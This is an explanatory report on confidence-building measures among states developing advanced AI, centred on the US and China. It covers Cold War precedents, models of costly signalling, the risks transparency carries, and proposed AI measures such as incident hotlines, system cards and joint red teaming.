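# Confidence-building measures among states developing advanced AI

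## What confidence-building measures are and why AI developers' governments consider them

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step by which a state makes its conduct or intentions easier for other states to see or predict, without limiting its own forces or technology. Examples include a direct telephone line between two defence ministries, a letter giving neighbours three weeks' notice of a large military exercise, and an invitation to foreign officers to observe it. Rival states adopted these practices during the Cold War, mainly to lower the risk of an unintended war, and later extended them to biological laboratories, outer space and computer networks. Advanced artificial intelligence is the newest field in which governments are trying them. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel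 for AI incidents, according to both Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

Diplomats usually work with a looser definition of confidence-building measures. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a framing paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines them, in the standard way, as planned procedures that prevent hostilities, avert escalation, reduce military tension and build trust between countries. Because this definition specifies only the purpose of the measures, almost anything could qualify. The United Nations' own list runs from joint sports events for soldiers to limits on the number of weapons in use. The narrower definition, which covers only measures that make states' activities visible without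 limiting them, has the advantage of distinguishing these measures from other things governments do about dangerous technology.

### Arms control, verification and domestic regulation

Arms control limits what states may build, keep or do. A promise to notify other states before exercising with more than 25,000 troops is a confidence-building measure, whereas a ban on such exercises would be arms control. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) applies much the same test to the new US-China dialogue and incident channel. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they would not restrain AI innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and they have no means of enforcement or verification.

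Verification means checking, by technical means or inspection, that a state does what it has agreed to do, without relying on that state's word. A confidence-building measure can rest on that word alone, as when a state gives notice of a military exercise. The two have sometimes overlapped. From 1986, European states that doubted a neighbour's compliance could demand to inspect its military activity at short notice, and diplomats classed that right as a confidence-building measure.

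Confidence-building measures address risks between states, whereas domestic regulation works between a government and the companies and consumers under its authority. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, draws this contrast. A law that makes a company test its model before selling it protects buyers at home. It can also reassure a foreign government, but only if that government can see the results and has some reason to believe them.

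Voluntary measures have common failings because no court or treaty enforces them. Puscas's framing paper lists selective implementation, deception and changes of course after a shift in domestic politics. But much of the appeal of voluntary measures also comes from their being non-binding. Shoker and colleagues point out that a government unwilling to stake its national credibility on a treaty may still join a voluntary scheme, that bargaining among a few parties takes less time and money, and that states can revise or drop a measure as the technology changes.

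### The families of measures

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' public repository, *Military confidence building measures*, sorts measures that have been tried into five categories. *Communication and coordination* includes hotlines, named points of contact, exchanges of data on forces and budgets, and advance notice of exercises and missile tests. *Observation and verification* includes invitations to watch manoeuvres, monitoring by third parties, and surveillance flights over one another's territory. *Cooperation and integration* includes joint search-and-rescue missions, shared crisis centres and joint research programmes. The other two are *training and education* and *military constraint* (limits on troops, weapons or exercises).

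For AI, Shoker and colleagues adapted this list into four headings. They kept communication and coordination, observation and verification, and cooperation and integration. They dropped constraint and training as categories and added transparency, which has no heading of its own in the UN scheme. They concede that many measures fit under more than one heading, so it would be a mistake to rely on the boundaries between them.

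The missing category, constraints, matters more because it is where confidence-building begins to overlap with arms control. Under the narrow definition, a constraint is already a small piece of arms control, whatever the document containing it is called. In a later UNIDIR report with the same title as the framing paper, Puscas sorts measures into actions to take (transparency and cooperation) and actions to avoid (constraint), and observes that states have promoted constraints less often in worldwide talks than in bilateral or regional ones.

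### Misperception and the security dilemma

Suppose a state moves several divisions towards a border for a yearly exercise. Its neighbour can see the columns on satellite pictures but doesn't know their orders. An attack would look the same at this stage, and waiting to find out could leave it too late to defend itself, so the neighbour calls up reserves and puts its aircraft on alert. The first state, which had planned only the exercise, sees this mobilisation and responds by preparing its own forces. Within days, the exercise has brought both armies to full readiness.

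European governments had this sort of case in mind during the Cold War. Global Partners Digital (2019) describes how states that already expected a war could mistake ordinary exercises, troop movements in border areas and uncoordinated movements at sea or in the air for preparations to attack. Worse, a real attack might begin under cover of an exercise. Advance notice helps with both problems because it tells neighbouring states the purpose of the exercise, the number of troops, the area and the dates, which they can compare with what they observe. They have less reason to mobilise if the details match, and they are warned if far more troops turn up than the notice listed or if troops turn up somewhere else.

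The example reflects what scholars of international relations call the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened, the other responds in kind, and both end up less safe. Misperception makes the dilemma worse but is not necessary for it. A state may read its rival's present intentions correctly and still worry about what the rival will want in ten years, when the weapons will still be there. The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* finds such a dilemma between the United States and China, as each strengthens its deterrence against the other.

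AI is prone to this kind of trouble because little about it is visibly military. Shoker and colleagues describe it as a general-purpose enabling technology rather than a weapon in itself. Unlike a tank division, a large data centre has many peaceful uses, and a foreign analyst looking at one from above cannot tell whether its chips are running office software, helping to plan an air campaign, or alternating between the two.

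Confidence-building measures aim to reduce uncertainty between rival states. As Puscas notes in a framing paper, they do not address the root causes of conflict. Not every disclosure reassures, because a state planning an attack can also send a friendly notice. A disclosure is informative only to the extent that making it would have put a hostile state at a disadvantage.

### From the Helsinki talks to AI

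The phrase "confidence-building measures" is older than the European talks that made it famous. In 1955 Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a draft resolution at the United Nations that urged early action on "confidence-building measures". They meant President Eisenhower's plan for exchanging military blueprints and allowing mutual aerial inspection, and the Soviet leader Bulganin's plan for control posts at strategic centres. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in 1963 and on rules for naval encounters in 1972, before most diplomats had a common name for such measures.

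The term "confidence-building measures" took hold in 1975 with the *Helsinki Final Act*, the closing document of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). In it, 35 states from inside and outside the two Cold War blocs agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead and to invite one another's observers. The stated purpose was to reduce the danger of armed conflict and of "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities". Under the Act, notification "rests upon a voluntary basis".

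In a history for the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the conference, the retired German colonel Wolfgang Richter writes that implementation was limited and selective for the next decade, while relations between the blocs worsened. The Stockholm Document of 1986 then tightened the rules and added inspections, and a series of Vienna Documents, from 1990 to 2011, built on it. Richter gives much of the credit to politics, noting that the Stockholm negotiations received an unexpected boost when Mikhail Gorbachev began to change Soviet policy. It is therefore unclear how much the measures improved relations and how much they resulted from that improvement.

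The idea spread from Europe. The UN General Assembly endorsed general guidelines for such measures in 1988. UN expert groups recommended measures for outer space in 2013 and for cyber security in 2013 and 2015. According to UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026), the cyber lists included sharing information on incidents and a directory of national contact points. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention exchange forms about their laboratories every year.

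Early writing on confidence-building measures for AI covered only military uses. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined machine learning in military systems and the risk that its limits could cause an inadvertent conflict. By 2023, Shoker and colleagues were writing about the general-purpose models that companies sell to the public.

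### What a frontier model is

In AI, a *model* is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, able to write software, analyse documents and carry out research tasks, among other things. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

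Developers produce a model in a *training run*, a computation that lasts weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. During the run, the chips gradually adjust a very large set of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. *Training compute* is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, though better methods can achieve the same capability with less.

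The run produces a set of numbers called the model's *weights*. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so a thief who copies the file gets the model without paying to train it. Some developers keep their weights secret and let customers use the model only through the company's servers. Others release *open weights*, which anyone may download, run and modify, and which the developer cannot recall after publishing them.

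A government could in principle announce an AI training run as it would a military exercise, by giving its size, place and starting date. But even an entirely honest announcement could tell a rival little about the result. An army knows roughly what its divisions can do, whereas Shoker and colleagues note that a newly trained model's capabilities are not obvious and that developers often discover them only through further testing.

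### Who builds frontier models, and what their governments fear

The United States and China build the world's most advanced AI systems, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading Chinese developers include Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the top American models by some months. This concentration makes confidence-building simpler in one respect, because an understanding between two governments would cover most of the frontier. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Lonergan quotes, described the aim of the talks as more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers".

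Each government worries that the other will gain a sudden military lead. Lonergan writes that armed forces hope to get better intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, and autonomous manoeuvre from AI. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Openness does not easily relieve this fear, because a state that reveals a large lead will alarm its rival and one that reveals a lag may invite pressure.

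Accidents, by contrast, benefit neither side. Puscas's framing paper describes a drone that strays into a neighbouring country's airspace at a time of high tension, and an air defence system that fires at an object posing no threat. Nobody has decided to start a fight in either case, and the outcome may depend on how quickly one government can explain itself to the other. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue for building communication channels now because the risk of destabilising incidents is growing and a crisis is a poor time to start.

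Governments also fear that criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors will misuse AI, especially for cyberattacks and biological weapons. An analysis from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS) calls this perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation between the two countries. A state can help its rival stop a terrorist without conceding anything about its own forces. Open-weight models complicate matters because once a company in one country publishes a model, malicious users everywhere can obtain it.

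Governments also fear that intentions will be misread. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, which Lonergan cites, China warned of deeper "strategic miscalculation", lost trust and escalating conflicts. Asia Times (2026) reported that, during preparations for the 2026 talks, Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in an AI summit to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Such commentary is not the same as a government's private assessment, but it is a small example of how easily an offer meant to reduce suspicion can itself be met with suspicion.

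A verified treaty would in principle do more than voluntary measures about several of these fears, but for now the politics do not favor one. In November 2026 Trump rejected global regulation of AI while President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between technical experts from both governments, and postponing red lines and restrictions on model releases until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

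The Helsinki states commanded the troops whose movements they announced, but private companies train most frontier models. Even for a modest exchange, a government that wants to tell its rival about a training run or a failed safety test must first learn of it from a company, which has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Shoker and colleagues therefore expect companies to carry out some of the measures themselves.

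## How disclosure reassures a rival and what it can cost

A disclosure reassures a rival only if a state with hostile plans would have been less likely to make it. Psychologists and political scientists have studied when this condition holds since the 1960s. Other scholars, studying why states rarely agree to limit their weapons, have looked at what a state gives away by disclosing information.

### Why peaceful states distrust each other

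*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will trap a stag and eat well. They all prefer the stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Each hunter will stay only while he expects the others to stay, so a hunter who voices doubt gives the others a reason to leave first. For states, trapping the stag corresponds to mutual disarmament, and chasing the rabbit corresponds to staying heavily armed while others disarm.

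How much trust cooperation requires depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A starving hunter may take a rabbit rather than help hunt a stag, even if he thinks well of his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states' internal affairs, which made it a threat to them.

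A small calculation shows the role of disclosure. Suppose a government must decide whether to hold back from a risky step, such as rushing a military AI system into service. It doesn't know whether its rival is restrained and will also hold back, or hostile and will take advantage. The government values the four possible outcomes as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 3 | −0.5 |
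| Government does not | 2 | 1 |

These payoffs have the same order as the hunters' preferences, with mutual restraint the best outcome for the government and holding back alone the worst. If *p* is the probability that the rival is restrained, holding back is worth 3*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) on average, and going ahead is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is worth more when *p* is above 0.6. A government that puts the chance at 0.5 will therefore go ahead, even if the rival is in fact restrained and making the same calculation.

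Now suppose the rival takes a confidence-building measure that 80% of restrained states and 40% of hostile states would take. Out of 100 states of each kind, 80 restrained and 40 hostile ones would take it, so the probability that the rival is restrained rises to 80 out of 120, or 0.67, and the government now does better by holding back. If 75% of hostile states would take the measure, the probability rises only to 80 out of 155, or 0.52, and the government goes ahead as before. The two measures could be equally friendly in tone, and restrained states are equally likely to take either, but only the first changes what the government does, because fewer hostile states would accept it.

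If the rival declines the first measure, the probability that it is restrained falls to 0.25, because 20 restrained states and 60 hostile ones would decline it.

Deep distrust takes more than one measure to overcome. The first measure raises the probability from 0.3 to only 0.46. A second measure of the same quality would raise it to 0.63, which is just enough, provided that it tests the rival independently of the first. A hostile state that has already set up a deception to pass one measure may find the next one easy to pass.

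The same arithmetic supports Jervis's point about vulnerability. Suppose early warning reduces the harm a hostile rival can do, so that the worst outcome is worth 0.5 instead of −0.5. Holding back is then the better choice whenever *p* is above one third, so the government would hold back at *p* = 0.5 without any reassurance. Advance notice of military activity can help in both ways, by improving a neighbour's opinion of the state that gives it and by leaving the neighbour less exposed if that opinion is wrong. The numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has a count of hostile and restrained states from which to calculate the real probabilities.

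### Costly signals and Kydd's model

Political scientists call an act a *costly signal* if a hostile state would lose more by it than other states would. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* traces the idea to a 1970 book by Jervis, which distinguished signals that a state can send "on the cheap" from behaviour that a state cannot fake because it is too costly or too much a part of what the state is.

A "costly" gesture is evidence of peaceful intent only if a hostile state would lose more by making it than a peaceful one would. Cutting the forces needed for an invasion meets this test, because a state that never meant to invade loses less by it. A lavish summit banquet proves nothing, because it costs a hostile government as much as a peaceful one. Disclosure can work in the same way as force cuts. Accurate notice of an exercise takes little from an army that only wants to train, but it deprives an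 army planning an attack of some of its surprise.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) modeled this formally in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. He concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a version with numerical payoffs. Two states meet twice, and each knows whether it is benign or hostile but not which the other is. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. For a hostile state, the first two payoffs are swapped, so it would rather exploit than cooperate. The stakes of the first meeting are α times those of the second.

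A hostile state may be tempted to pose as benign by cooperating in the first meeting. Whatever the other side does, cooperating earns it α less than not cooperating would. In return, it gets a chance to exploit a trusting partner in the second meeting, which is worth 2 if the partner is benign. If *t* is the probability that the partner is benign, posing is not worthwhile once α is greater than 2*t*.

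A benign state that cooperates in the first round gains α if its partner is benign and loses α if its partner is hostile. With probability *t*, it also gets second-round cooperation worth 2. It therefore cooperates if α(1 − 2*t*) is less than 2*t*. When *t* is one third, the two conditions together put the first-round stakes between two thirds and two times the second-round stakes. In this range, only benign states cooperate in the first round, so cooperating reveals that a state is benign. If the stakes are lower, hostile states also cooperate to appear benign, and if they are higher, benign states find the risk too great.

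In Kydd's model, however little trust there is at the start, some range of first-round stakes makes a signal both believable and safe enough to send. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another's intentions, had argued that this is almost never possible because a signal is either too easy to send to mean anything or too dangerous to try. The workable range in the model narrows quickly as trust falls, however. With *t* at one in ten, the first-round stakes must be between 20% and 25% of the later ones, and no foreign ministry can measure stakes that finely.

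Yoder and Haynes also tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, whom they paired at random over 18 sessions in an economics laboratory at Purdue University. Each player was told their own type and the chance that their partner was benign (one in three, one in two or two in three). They played both rounds for small sums of money, and between rounds they were paid for guessing their partner's type correctly. Cooperation in the first round did indicate a benign player more reliably when the stakes in that round were higher. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were a fifth of those in the second round, and nearly 85% when they were double. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's model implies.

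However, the students cooperated far less often than the model implies. When initial trust was low, 60 to 80% of benign pairs ended up in conflict even at intermediate stakes. The results may not carry over to governments in a crisis, which face far higher stakes than students playing for a dollar and have intelligence services and more time to think. But Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation, so the shortfall is hard to dismiss. Reassurance seems to work in the direction Kydd described, but it seems weakest when rivals trust each other least and so need it most.

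### Osgood's graduated steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical procedure long before the formal models. In a 1962 book he called it *Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction*, or GRIT, and described it as an arms race in reverse. One side starts with a conciliatory step, without waiting for negotiations. Under Osgood's rules, reprinted in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the state should announce each step publicly beforehand, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the rival to respond in some form. It should vary the steps across fields and places so that the rival cannot predict the next one, and take larger risks only as the rival reciprocates. It should keep going for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing or trouble breaks out elsewhere.

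According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the state taking it, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something had changed. These two requirements roughly match the upper and lower limits of Kydd's range. The rule about persistence also fits Kydd's reasoning, since a hostile state can imitate one friendly gesture more easily than a year of them.

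The usual example of GRIT began in June 1963, when President Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later, and the two sides agreed on their hotline within ten days of the speech. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed. The Belfer Center article lists further reciprocal steps, including cuts in defence budgets, in the production of nuclear material for weapons and in front-line troops in Central Europe.

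It is doubtful that anyone was following Osgood's plan. The Belfer Center article describes Kennedy as familiar with the book, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that he himself had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind when he gave the speech. By autumn the exchange was slowing down. The Clinton St. Quarterly quotes the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who blamed objections from allies, especially West Germany, and the approaching election year. Moscow had also begun to offer its own initiatives, which Washington had to match to preserve the new goodwill.

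The episode is weak evidence for a general rule. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, and they might have sought an understanding regardless of who moved first. Kennedy's first step was also restraint rather than disclosure. Disclosure alone will usually send a weaker signal than restraint, unless revealing the information would hurt the disclosing state if it were hostile.

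### What transparency exposes

Information can hurt a peaceful state as well. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states run expensive arms races when they could often keep the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing not to. It argues that states refuse such agreements because inspectors who can see everything relevant to the agreement will also see much else. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the explanation, according to the paper, because a state could make cheating impossible to hide by letting the other side's inspectors go anywhere at any time.

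Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Greater openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war, because its inspectors learn where things are, how well the other side guards them and how strong its other forces are. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking, or by arming itself, than by keeping the bargain. If deterring cheating requires more openness than that limit allows, no agreement is possible. If openness gave the monitoring state no military advantage, some level of monitoring in the model would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

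Their most vivid case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam's life. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's internal security.

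High-level American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. They thought that very few states with nothing to hide would refuse, so they treated the refusal as stronger evidence than it was. This mistake contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Revealing weakness can be as dangerous as revealing strength. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that limits on land and air forces would have required. Its stocks of war material had in some respects fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty's safety depended on other countries not knowing about what the First Lord called "the bareness of the cupboard". Ministers also worried about what France would learn. Britain had guaranteed France's security against German attack, and France would have had reason to doubt that guarantee if it had known how low the stocks were. The naval treaties of the period limited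 large warships without inspections, because these ships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work.

The three settings Coe and Vaynman study (Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much arming safer inspections would have prevented. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks can block a treaty at home mainly because intrusive monitoring is too dangerous for governments to accept enough of it to satisfy the hawks. The two explanations are hard to distinguish because officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can always cite the risk of spying.

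A confidence-building measure sets no limit on arms, so a government doesn't have to reveal enough to prove compliance and can withhold information that would endanger it. But the less a government discloses, the more easily a hostile government could disclose the same, and the less the disclosure reassures a rival.

### What AI disclosures could give away

Some technologies make this problem worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) compares 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy rely on them. When the uses are hard to tell apart, monitoring has to be more intrusive. When the technology is widely used, intrusive monitoring exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. Technologies with both problems, such as drones, cyber weapons and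 space systems, fall in a "dead zone" where arms control has almost always failed. Advanced AI, with its many civilian uses, appears to belong there too.

A government that reveals an AI lead may spur its rival to catch up. Coe and Vaynman cite work by other scholars showing that a state may conceal its military strength even when concealment leads to war, because an opponent that knew its strength would prepare against it. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb shows how the fear of falling behind can drive a programme. Jervis recounts that opponents of a crash effort thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe all but certain. A Chinese or American official who learns of a rival's unreleased model will hear both arguments at home. News that a certain approach worked may also save the rival months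 of trying others. This risk is smaller for models already on sale, which anyone can test.

Admitting a lag carries the opposite risk, as it did for interwar Britain. If a government disclosed that a chip shortage was holding back its largest training runs, the country restricting chip sales to it would have a reason to tighten the restrictions. Allies who had counted on the disclosing country's technology might look for other suppliers.

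A declaration listing each large data centre's address, power supply and number of chips would help an honest rival check the total, but could also help a hostile one choose targets for spying or sabotage. Coe and Vaynman give a similar reason why the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Access to those bases could have given the United States valuable targeting information.

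Safety findings are often harmless to disclose. But a full account of how a model got around its safeguards also shows others how to get around them, at least until the developer fixes the fault, and an account of how the developer found the problem may reveal how it trained the model. Some safety techniques also make models more capable.

Coe and Vaynman found that during the Cold War, the United States believed its openness put it at a disadvantage against the closed Soviet Union, so it pressed for inspections that Moscow resisted. A state with a free press and civilian-owned sites also has fewer secrets for inspectors to discover by accident than one whose government controls the press and whose military runs the sites. Washington and Beijing could therefore agree to identical AI disclosures but reveal very different amounts of secret information.

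### The distillation accusations of 2026

Fear of technological theft already limits what the United States and China can share. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, without needing access to the stronger model's weights.

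Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, according to a November 2026 Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice in talks that July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

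The accusation matters for confidence-building even if it is exaggerated. Officials who believe that a rival can copy a model's abilities from its answers will want to guard those answers. If Chinese specialists asked to run a long series of safety tests on an American model, the thousands of questions and replies could look to American officials much like the conduct that the agencies had just condemned. A written summary with scores and a few sample answers would reveal far less, because distillation requires answers in bulk, but the Chinese specialists would have to rely on the samples the Americans chose.

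The accusation came in the same month that the US and China agreed to open their dialogue and incident channel. A government can want transparency about accidents and still believe that transparency about its best models would help a competitor.

### Partial truths, showcase sites and hidden projects

A state can deceive its rival without saying anything false. It might publish an accurate list of civilian data centres but leave out the one its armed forces use, or report only the safety tests its models passed. The rival learns that the disclosed information is true but may wrongly infer that the disclosure is complete.

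A host can similarly use a showcase site, inviting visitors to a well-run laboratory and letting them assume the others resemble it. For AI the showcase could be a model, with the developer presenting a restricted version for testing and keeping another for its own government. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count making sure that outsiders test the right model among the main difficulties of evaluating a foreign system.

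Hidden projects are the most serious form of incomplete disclosure. A government might declare some activities in full and conceal a separate programme, as the Soviet Union did when it submitted false declarations about its biological facilities. Iraq concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War and most of its biological weapons programme for years afterwards. According to Coe and Vaynman, outsiders discovered what was missing only after a family quarrel led Saddam Hussein's son-in-law to defect.

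Civilian technology provides good cover for military AI work. Vaynman and Volpe note that states could once disguise a metal warship as a merchant vessel, but the changes made it a worse warship. A data centre can switch from commercial to military work without such changes. Advances in distributed training also let several data centres act as one, so a secret training run doesn't have to take place in one conspicuous building. For that reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips through their narrow supply chain than search for secret sites.

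The possibility of deception also lowers the value of honest disclosures. If most hostile states could stage a convincing visit, then a visit, like the measure that 75% of them would take, does little to show that a host is peaceful. Lying is still difficult and risky, because each lie has to remain consistent with satellite images, chip purchases and whatever defectors say, and a state caught in one lie will have more trouble getting others to believe its later statements. Disclosures reassure a rival most when it can independently check at least part of them.

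### Ways to reveal less

Governments can reduce most of these risks by choosing what to disclose and when. To avoid giving rivals a list of targets, a state can report its national total of AI chips instead of the number at each address. Scher and Thiergart describe devices on chips that might confirm only a chip's general location. However, a rival can't easily check a national total, whereas it can count the chips in a building it has visited.

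Governments can protect their developers' methods by delaying disclosure. A government can wait to describe a fault abroad until the developer has repaired it, or wait to report a training run until the finished model is on sale and the rival can already see the lead. Late information still helps states judge a rival's habits over the years, but it is no use to an official who needs to know immediately whether a malfunction was an attack.

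If states promise to report only training runs above a certain size, smaller experimental work stays confidential, and leaving out a minor project does not look like a lie. They can also report in broad bands, which hides the exact size of a lead or lag. The example of the interwar warships suggests setting the threshold to cover large, slow projects. These are the easiest to check, and states lose least by disclosing them because a rival would probably notice them anyway. However, a state with something to hide can avoid reporting a large run by dividing it into smaller ones.

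A state can safely show a trusted third party more than it could show a rival. Coe and Vaynman consider a third party that receives full access and reports only whether the state has kept its promise. In principle, this removes the conflict between transparency and security, but both sides must believe that the third party will report honestly and keep foreign spies out. Spies penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. Technical substitutes, such as secure processors that run only tests both sides have approved, require similar trust in whoever builds the hardware. To address this, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest joint designs or duplicate parts from each bloc.

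The negotiations over intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s show how careful design can limit what inspections reveal. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American policymakers eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections of their own sites either. A later American proposal confined access to a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the other missiles made there. Soviet leaders had also reconsidered their military's objections. They decided that the generals mostly wanted to avoid embarrassment over waste and incompetence, and that inspections of this kind would have little effect on the balance of power.

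## The measures proposed for advanced AI

In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) suggested the Cold War's information-sharing arrangements as one model for managing the risks of military competition in AI. Horowitz and Paul Scharre developed the idea into a list of measures for CNAS in January 2021. They worried that armed forces would cut testing short to keep up with rivals, and that an autonomous drone in a disputed area would follow its programming when a human pilot would have held back.

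To discourage hasty deployment, Horowitz and Scharre suggested that governments describe their testing procedures, agree on common standards and support shared civilian research on safety. For encounters between autonomous vehicles, they suggested rules of behaviour, markings showing how autonomous a vehicle is, and areas the vehicles would stay out of. They also suggested a code of conduct, direct talks between armed forces, and Track II dialogues, meaning talks between non-officials of rival states.

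They offered these as ideas to study rather than recommendations, and gave drawbacks for each. The most awkward drawback is that a state which helps its rival test AI properly may later face more reliable enemy weapons, so it has to decide whether it fears those more than accident-prone ones.

### The 2023 workshop

The workshop's proceedings, by Shoker and colleagues, have 23 named authors. They came from the workshop's hosts, OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, and from Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and several research institutes. None of the named organisations is Chinese, so the proposed measures reflect what mostly American specialists thought a rival might accept. The specialists acknowledged that nearly all of the measures had limits.

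*Crisis hotlines* would let one government ask another whether a person or a machine had caused an incident. They work only if the other side answers, and the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary during the balloon crisis of February 2023. *Incident sharing* would pool reports of failures and near misses. Participants could not settle which model behaviours count as incidents, why a company would report its own, or how to ensure reports are accurate while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy.

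*System cards* are developers' public reports on a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. Outsiders often can't check them, because a card may describe an early version of the model that the company never releases. A state might also have reasons to overstate or understate what its models can do. Workshop participants therefore proposed supplementing the cards with *joint red teaming*, in which testers from several organisations try to make a model misbehave. They also proposed *table-top exercises*, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis. Both measures need some of the trust they are supposed to create, and the proceedings acknowledge that even a simulation can be hard to organise when trust is low.

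*Content provenance and watermarks* would help a government tell a real video of a foreign leader from a generated one. However, paraphrasing can remove a text's watermark, and ordinary compression can remove some image watermarks. Some states may also prefer fakes that nobody can trace. Under *dataset and evaluation sharing*, laboratories would exchange safety tests and examples of requests that a model should refuse. US arms-export rules restrict what laboratories can share with foreigners about weapons, and refusals protect only against dangers already identified.

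Workshop participants also did not settle who would fund and run these schemes. They thought access to shared data might attract some states, but doubted it would attract the United States or China, which already have plenty.

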